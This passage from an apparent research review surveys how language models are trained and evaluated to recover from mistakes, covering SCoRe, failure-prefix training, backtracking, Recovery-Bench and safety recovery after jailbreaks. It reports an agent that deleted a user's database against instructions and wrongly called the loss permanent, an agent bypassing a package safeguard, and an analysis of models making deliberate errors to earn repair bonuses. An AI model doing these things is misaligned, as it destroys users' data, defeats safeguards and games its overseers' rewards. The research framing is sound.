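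Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. The starting model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between attempts, while the SCoRe-trained model's rose by 4.4. Almost all of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where this happened fell by 14.4 points, while the share that went from wrong to right rose by only 1.2. On the programming test, the gain came mainly from fixing wrong answers, which rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of problems. The same training can therefore teach a model to keep its right answers on one task and to fix its wrong ones on another, and a single "self-correction" score doesn't distinguish between the two.

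Both stages contributed. Removing the first stage cut the improvement between attempts on MATH from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6. Reinforcement learning on single attempts produced the best first answers (61.8%), but revision then lowered accuracy to 59.4%. The starting model lost much more accuracy when it revised, so rewarding single answers had helped somewhat. Today's reasoning models do much of their checking before they answer, which makes a separate second attempt less important than it was in 2024.

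### Starting from the opening of a failed answer

As models improve, they get less practice on their own mistakes, because most training problems no longer produce any. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, all 16 attempts will be correct 85% of the time, and GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from. More generally, GRPO weights each problem in proportion to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate. This factor is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and 0.1 at 99%.

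Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, get around this by starting each attempt partway through a failed answer. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small distilled reasoning model that they too call a "base model". The procedure has four steps:

1. The model attempts each of 7,500 MATH training problems 128 times, and the researchers keep the 2,147 problems that it solved between 121 and 127 times.
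2. They take one failed answer to each problem and cut it at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length.
3. The model continues 32 times from each cut, and they keep the opening from which it succeeds closest to half the time.
4. RLVR then starts from the problem plus this opening and rewards correct final answers as usual.

Training that used failed answers to easy problems raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary RLVR on the same problems reached 40.7%. Training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty reached 44.0%, or 44.4% when the model could write longer answers. Using the failed answers therefore helped about as much as training on new, harder problems.

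For the recovery test, Kim and colleagues chose 131 MATH500 questions that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They cut one of each model's own failed answers at 10% to 90% of its length and had the model continue 32 times from each cut. They repeated this with correct answers. Accuracy fell in all models as they were given more of a failed answer, but it fell more slowly in those trained with the new method. The table gives accuracy when the models started from scratch and when they continued from the first 30% of an answer.

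| Model | From scratch | After a failed answer's opening | After a correct answer's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary RLVR, same problems | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary RLVR, new medium problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failure prefixes, chosen for 50% success | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Failure prefixes, always cut halfway | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

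Further ordinary RLVR did not improve recovery. Accuracy after a failed opening was practically unchanged from the starting model in one case and two points lower in the other, and the harm done by the opening grew from 12.0 points to 13.1 and 16.9. Lin and colleagues measured a fivefold improvement after RLVR, but their model started in a non-reasoning mode and seldom recovered before RLVR. The model here had already learned to reflect from R1's texts. RLVR may improve recovery a great deal while a model is first learning to check its work and add little afterwards, unless the training creates more opportunities to practise recovering.

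The test has the advantage of using natural errors, but each model continued from different failures, and the newly trained models' failures may have been easier to recover from. The first 30% of a failed answer may also not contain an error yet. Even so, the newly trained models beat the starting model by 9 to 11 points, a large gap that persisted when the failed answers were cut at other points.

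The two models trained on failure prefixes were more accurate than the starting model when they answered from scratch, but about 5 points less accurate when they continued from the opening of a correct answer. They seem to have learned to treat any opening as unreliable, which was usually right in training because every opening came from a failed answer. Including openings from correct answers might teach them to tell the two apart, but Kim and colleagues did not try this.

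Preparing the data also takes a lot of computation. The model generated 3.32 billion tokens to find suitable problems and 1.94 billion to choose the cuts. Stopping early and testing fewer cuts would reduce these figures to 0.64 and 0.11 billion. Always cutting halfway removes the need to choose cuts and lowers accuracy only from 44.5% to 44.3%. When progress stalled, collecting new failures from the improved model raised average accuracy by another 0.5 points. All of these results come from one small model and from mathematics. BudgetMix makes a comparable change for agents, but varies where a training attempt ends instead of where it begins.

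### Withdrawing unsafe text

A related method defends against misuse by training models to withdraw unsafe text they have begun to write. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, the model outputs the kind of violation and the number of tokens to withdraw, and the software removes those tokens from what the user sees. SFT on 300,000 examples with inserted violations teaches the model this command, and reinforcement learning then trains it on violations in its own outputs. Attacks that planted harmful text partway through an answer succeeded 81% of the time against the ordinary Llama 3 8B chat model and 3% of the time after this training, while scores on four general benchmarks hardly changed. An earlier recipe had badly damaged answer quality, and a judge model preferred its answers to those of an ordinary chat model in only 28.2% of comparisons. The researchers attribute this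 to generic, low-quality answers in the earlier training data. When they inserted violations into good answers from the model they were training, the figure rose to 49.4%, so backtracking itself need not make answers worse.

### Redirecting a failed answer without retraining

A model that can already solve a problem may need only an interruption at the right place to recover from a failed attempt. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* proposes UPTURN, which leaves the reasoning model unchanged and trains only two very small networks. One estimates whether a finished answer is correct. If the answer is probably wrong, the other chooses a paragraph break at which to cut it. UPTURN then keeps the text before the cut, adds the user message "Resolve this concisely.", and lets the model continue in a new turn. Training the second network requires only a record of which cuts led to correct final answers.

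They compared 32 ordinary attempts per problem with 16 attempts plus at most one redirection of each. With redirection, average accuracy across four reasoning models and six mathematics tests rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. Inserting words such as "wait" and "hmm", or even full instructions, into the model's own reasoning gave success rates close to those of simply continuing from where the reasoning was cut off. The same text worked much better in a user message, and even an empty user message helped.

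This fits the evidence that models treat a user's text differently from their own, but it seems to conflict with Tsui's success with "Wait". The likely reason for the difference is that Tsui's chat models would often have stopped after the error, and the extra word kept them going, whereas a reasoning model in the middle of its work is already writing and has probably written "wait" many times.

A large part of the gain, however, comes from finishing within the token limit. The main experiment limited each answer to about 8,000 tokens, and many attempts ran out before giving an answer. Cutting off the reasoning and asking for a concise solution helps the model finish even if the reasoning contained no mistake. With 16,000 tokens, the advantage over ordinary attempts shrank to about 5 points for two Qwen3 models, and with 24,000 it vanished. Only a distilled DeepSeek model still gained 7 points.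 Redirection is therefore most useful when answers must be short, and the 18-point average gain overstates how many reasoning errors it repaired.

The method did little damage to answers that were already right. Redirecting every attempt instead of only the suspicious ones left average accuracy at 55.2%, almost the same as before. The method also added 6.1 points on average to models after further GRPO training, so the two approaches can be combined.

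### Errors to practise on and correct work to protect

All of these methods have a model continue from text that contains mistakes, and favour continuations that correct them. They differ in where the mistakes come from and in whether they discourage needless corrections.

| Method | Source of the errors | Protection for correct work | Effect on correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections in pretraining | Inserted by a program | At most rates, most steps contain no error | Models seldom went back at error rates up to 0.2 |
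| Repair pairs in DPO | An existing collection | None in the second stage | Not measured separately |
| SCoRe | The model itself | Penalty for spoiling a right answer | Spoiled answers on MATH fell from 15.8% to 1.4% |
| Failure prefixes | The model itself | None | About 5 points less accurate after correct openings |
| Withdrawing unsafe text | Inserted, then the model itself | Penalty for needless withdrawal | General benchmarks unchanged |
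| Redirection | The model itself | A network selects suspicious answers | Little harm even without selection |

Training a model on its own errors brought the clearest gains in recovery, and SCoRe's comparison with SFT shows why errors from other sources work less well. But training on failure prefixes, which also came from the model itself, made it worse at using correct text. A model needs to train on both correct and incorrect text, with an incentive to treat them differently.

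The stage at which a method acts could also matter, because later preference fine-tuning could undo what a model learned from corrections in pretraining or SFT data. None of these studies applied ordinary preference fine-tuning to its trained models afterwards. Doing so and then repeating the recovery test would show directly whether the ability to recover survives.

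## Whether recovery should be a target of training and evaluation

Developers can't tell whether a model can still recover from its mistakes after later training unless they measure it. Most benchmarks start each task from a clean state and report how many tasks a model completes. *ContinuityBench*, a 2026 framework that interrupts agents partway through a task and compares these runs with uninterrupted ones, describes recovery as largely unmeasured.

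### Starting from someone else's failure

*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from the agent-building company Letta, is the best-known attempt to score recovery separately. Letta had the small model GPT-4o-mini attempt command-line tasks and kept the failed attempts. Five other models then took over the failed attempts, given the files as GPT-4o-mini had left them and a record of its commands. They completed 11.2% of the tasks on average, compared with 26.3% when they started fresh.

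The models' ranking also changed between fresh starts and recovery. Claude 4 Sonnet completed the most tasks from a fresh start, 34.8%, but came third in recovery. GPT-5 completed only 20.2% from a fresh start but came first in recovery. *Recovery-Bench* concludes in its conference abstract that resilience to an earlier failure is a distinct measure of performance.

Letta also varied how much of the failed attempt the models inherited. The leftover files alone lowered success considerably, adding a summary of the earlier commands lowered it further, and the full record lowered it the most. More information about the failure made recovery harder, as it often does when an agent's history contains its own errors.

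GPT-4o-mini made the mistakes in the benchmark, so it doesn't measure how well the five models recover from their own. Some of the drop may also come from selection, because the recovery test contains only tasks that GPT-4o-mini had failed. The rankings are also out of date. Letta took its tasks from Terminal-Bench, and by May 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 74.6% on a later version of it. On that version's leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% with one agent program and 66.3% with another, so a fair comparison also has to use the same agent program for every model.

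### Whether final success is enough

If recovery is useful, it should already raise the share of tasks that a model completes, which makes a separate score look redundant. Let $e$ be the share of first answers that are wrong, $r$ the share of those that the model repairs, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Final accuracy is then

$$(1-e)(1-s) + e\,r$$

A model's final success rate includes its recoveries, but models that recover at very different rates can have the same score. Suppose one model errs on 10% of tasks and repairs none of its errors, while another errs on 50% and repairs 80% of them. If neither spoils correct work, both succeed on 90% of tasks. If both models instead start from files that already contain a mistake, and their repair rates carry over, the first always fails and the second succeeds 80% of the time. On tasks where mistakes are permanent, the first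 stays at 90% and the second falls to 50%. The final success rate is enough to choose a model only if the test resembles the intended use.

A model can also recover from individual errors and still fail the task. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) tested how well general-purpose agents control robots. In one of its 12 benchmarks, the agents eventually recovered from 32% of failed actions but completed only 4% of the episodes with three or more failures. Developers need both figures, because the completion rate alone doesn't show whether an agent ever recovers from an error.

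However, counting errors is less objective than checking a final answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 reasoning texts that contained an error but ended correctly. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer, and in some of the others, the model had repaired the error itself. In a pilot, the reviewers disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, where a false start may or may not count as a mistake.

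### High recovery rates in worse models

Ranking models by recovery rate alone can put the less accurate one first. A model that makes 20 errors in 100 answers and repairs 10 of them has a recovery rate of 50% and ends with 90 correct answers. A model that makes 5 errors and repairs one has a recovery rate of 20% but ends with 96 correct answers.

This has happened in practice. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older chat models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and asked them to check the solutions they had got wrong. The last column is calculated from these results and assumes that checking would not have made any right answers wrong, which Li did not test.

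| Model | Wrong at first | Corrected | Recovery rate | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 5 | 16.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 45 | 26.8% | 75.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 43 | 29.1% | 79.0% |

Li attributes DeepSeek's lower recovery rate to a stronger model's remaining errors being deeper. Arithmetic slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, although each model classified its own errors. DeepSeek's recovery rate is based on only 30 errors, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%. DeepSeek is clearly more accurate, but it may not be worse at recovering.

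Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting errors and repairs together. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) reports both for eight models, using a language model to label about 4,000 errors in 1,805 runs. Claude Opus 4.5 made 2.09 errors per task and recovered from 87.0% of them, while Qwen 3 Coder made 3.04 and recovered from 83.5%. The recovery rates are close, but multiplying errors per task by the share not recovered gives 0.27 unrepaired errors per task for Opus and 0.50 for Qwen.

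Snorkel AI, which sells training data, goes further and argues that recovery, not avoiding errors, separates success from failure. Successful runs averaged 2.09 errors with a recovery rate of 95.0%, while failed runs averaged 2.71 errors with a rate of 73.5%. The argument is partly circular, because a run usually fails when an error remains unrepaired. Recovery rates also depend heavily on the kind of error. Agents recovered in 96% of cases where a file lacked permission to run, but in only 16% of cases where a network address could not be found, which is often impossible to fix from inside the task.

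### Rewarding repairs without rewarding mistakes

Training for a high recovery score could teach a model to make mistakes that it can then repair. Suppose a correct final answer earns 1, each successful repair earns a bonus $b$, and the model repairs an error with probability $q$. If its first answer is right with probability $p$, an honest attempt earns on average

$$p + (1-p)\,q\,(1+b),$$

while a deliberate error earns $q(1+b)$. The deliberate error pays more whenever

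$$b > \frac{1}{q} - 1.$$

Whether a model can increase its expected reward by making errors on purpose does not depend on its accuracy $p$. If it repairs only half of its errors, the bonus has to exceed 1 before this strategy works. But a model that errs on purpose can choose an error it knows how to fix, and at a repair rate of $q = 0.95$, a bonus of 0.06 is enough.

If training rewards only the final result, with no bonus for progress, a deliberate error never increases the reward. First attempts can still get worse, as happened when Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained a programming agent whose complete runs improved while its single actions deteriorated. SCoRe does give a bonus for progress, but its first attempts showed little sign of deliberate failure.

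Another solution is to train repair separately from the attempt that failed. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) let an agent attempt command-line tasks and saved the state of the computer after a failed attempt. In a separate exercise, the agent continued from that state 16 times, and GRPO compared these continuations only with one another. The actions that caused the failure are never rewarded for the repair, so the agent gains nothing by failing first.

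They started from Qwen3.5-9B, which they call a base model although it had already been post-trained. It completed 20.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. SFT on successful recoveries by a stronger model raised this to 25.8%. Standard GRPO reached 28.0%, and GRPO with recovery practice reached 34.8%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the difference between the two GRPO versions is about six tasks. With recovery practice, the agent also recovered more often from all five kinds of error the researchers distinguished, but for four of them it recovered from at most 32% of errors.

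Ordinary training doesn't reliably bring such gains. Kang and colleagues compared two reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of first answers rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. They also fine-tuned two chat models on solutions to the same 6,000 problems, using training sets in which none, some or all of the solutions corrected a wrong answer. Across these sets, the chance that a model followed a wrong answer with a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen. Examples of correction may therefore be a poor way to teach late correction to a model already learning from long reasoning texts.

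Training on tasks that only move forward might make recovery worse. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) led computer-use agents off course and tested whether they returned to the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, an agent specialised for computer tasks, did so without being asked in fewer than 1% of cases. Asking agents to restore a given state raised success by about 18 points on average, but the specialised agents gained much less than general-purpose models. Bang and colleagues suggest that the agents' specialised training may have weakened recovery. They did not test the models from which these agents were trained, so the difference could have other causes. The test also gives no credit to an agent that fixes the problem without going back.

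Better recovery did not clearly help these agents complete tasks. With an added recovery procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. A failed attempt to return to an earlier screen can leave an agent worse off, for example if it then continues as if that screen were open.

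### Wrongful revisions and longer answers

A model under pressure to revise may change correct work. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), which examines how models respond to other models' answers, defines two rates that keep the good and bad changes apart. If $a_0$ is the first answer, $a_f$ the final one and $t$ the correct one, they are

$$\text{harmful} = P(a_f \neq t \mid a_0 = t), \qquad \text{beneficial} = P(a_f = t \mid a_0 \neq t).$$

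The harmful rate is the rate of wrongful revision, and measuring it requires test items whose first answer is right.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) showed models and people their own earlier answers and asked whether they agreed. One task was to identify the reasoning behind a given answer to a mathematics problem. People's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%. Four chat models stayed level or got slightly worse, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet falling from 82.9% to 81.5%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose only from 94.8% to 95.3%. The models revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to distinguish the two. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same general pattern.

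The researchers then told each model whether its answer was right. The models kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers but corrected only 17% to 41% of the wrong ones. Ruling out the first answer and guessing among the other three would have corrected 33%, and two of the five models did worse than that. For these two, the feedback helped mainly by keeping them from changing right answers.

Revision can help without outside information if the second look uses the information already in the question better than the first. Tao and colleagues argue that it cannot, but the people in their own study improved without any outside information. The wording of the request also matters. In a film-rating task where revision made every model worse, telling the models to revise only if they found a specific error sharply reduced the number of revisions and prevented some of the harm.

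Few direct measurements of wrongful revision exist for recent models. The trivia experiment with Gemma 3 27B suggests a low rate, since the model accepted nearly all its correct answers. But if 95% of a model's first answers are right and it changes 2% of those to wrong ones, it has to correct 38% of its errors to keep its accuracy from falling.

Checking also makes answers longer. Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning as soon as it reached a first answer, which saved 29.9% of its tokens across five mathematics tests. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the number of wrong answers rose by a quarter. A small classifier that allowed more reflection on some problems reduced the drop in accuracy to 2.9 points and still saved 24.5% of the tokens. Whether the extra tokens are worth using depends on how serious an error would be, and readers can't judge this from a recovery score reported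 without token use.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Repair is less valuable when an action destroys something. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes an agent that deleted a user's database despite being told not to touch anything. The agent then said the data could not be restored, but the user tried anyway and got it back. Preventing the deletion would have been better than any repair, but the agent also failed at recovery because it wrongly judged the damage to be permanent.

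How much an agent can repair varies greatly between environments. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replayed part of an agent's run, applied the known correct actions and checked whether they still produced the required result. They did in 87.4% of cases in a telecom customer-service simulation, 63.3% in a retail one and 7.6% on software repairs. The software figure may be too low, because an agent might find another way to fix the code. Still, a recovery rate of 50% would be poor in the telecom simulation and possibly excellent on software repairs.

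Some repairs cause new damage. Snorkel AI counts an agent as having recovered when it installs software by overriding a safeguard that protects the system's own packages. That may be harmless in a disposable test environment, but it could break other programs on a user's computer. An evaluation should therefore check what else the repair changed, and report permanent damage separately instead of averaging it with errors that an agent can fix.

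### Recovery after a misaligned turn

The same idea can apply to harmful behaviour. *Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso et al., 2026) proposes measuring whether a model returns to acceptable behaviour after an unsafe reply. The researchers had 48 students try to make Minerva-7B-instruct, a chat model, produce harmful content. They analysed 597 conversations and used a safety classifier to label every message. They counted the first safe reply after an unsafe one as recovery, and also measured how long unsafe behaviour lasted and how long the model then stayed safe.

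The measured recovery rate depended on which of two classifiers was used. The smaller one found unsafe replies in 202 conversations and a recovery in 87 of those (43%), while the larger one found unsafe replies in 193 and a recovery in 66 (34%). The average period of safe behaviour after a recovery also differed, at 3.7 turns with the smaller classifier and 2.3 with the larger. The smaller classifier agreed with human judgements of whole conversations only 77% of the time, and the larger only 70%.

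The definition is lenient, because a safe reply to a harmless message counts as recovery. In one conversation, the model gave unsafe replies for four turns, answered a harmless message safely and then became unsafe again. The students also tended to move on once an attack had worked, which often ended the conversation before the model could recover. Sorokoletova and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they tested only one model at one stage of training. A stricter test would repeat the harmful request after the unsafe reply. The results would also have to include how often the model becomes unsafe, because recovery can't be measured in a model that never does.

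### What a fair evaluation would report

*GTAGym* (2026), a test of agents in video games, separately reports how often a first error occurs across all 150 tasks and how often agents recover from it. An agent recovers if, within ten decisions of the error, it completes the task or makes renewed progress in two consecutive steps. Unclear cases count as failures. Agents recovered from 179 of 565 first errors, or 31.7%.

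Such a time limit can change the result considerably. In one of the *AgentRoboCritic* benchmarks, agents recovered from 25% of failed actions within ten actions but from 63% by the end of the episode. Evaluators should therefore state the limit they use and, where possible, report the recovery rate at several limits.

To find out what preference fine-tuning does, researchers would need to take the same measurements immediately before and after it. The made-up figures below are for a model tested on 1,000 problems.

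| Measure | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| First answers wrong | 300 | 200 |
| Own errors repaired | 120 (40%) | 60 (30%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 14 (2%) | 8 (1%) |
| Final accuracy | 80.6% | 85.2% |
| Accuracy after an injected error | 45% | 30% |
| Accuracy after the same text without the error | 85% | 88% |
| Tokens per answer | 600 | 450 |

DPO improved this model's final accuracy and cost but weakened its recovery. Accuracy after the same injected errors fell from 45% to 30%. Accuracy without the injected errors rose, so the model did not get worse at continuing a solution in general. It also repaired a smaller share of its own errors after DPO, but that could just mean the remaining errors were harder. Repeating the injection test with the errors in the user's message would help show whether the model had lost the ability to correct them.
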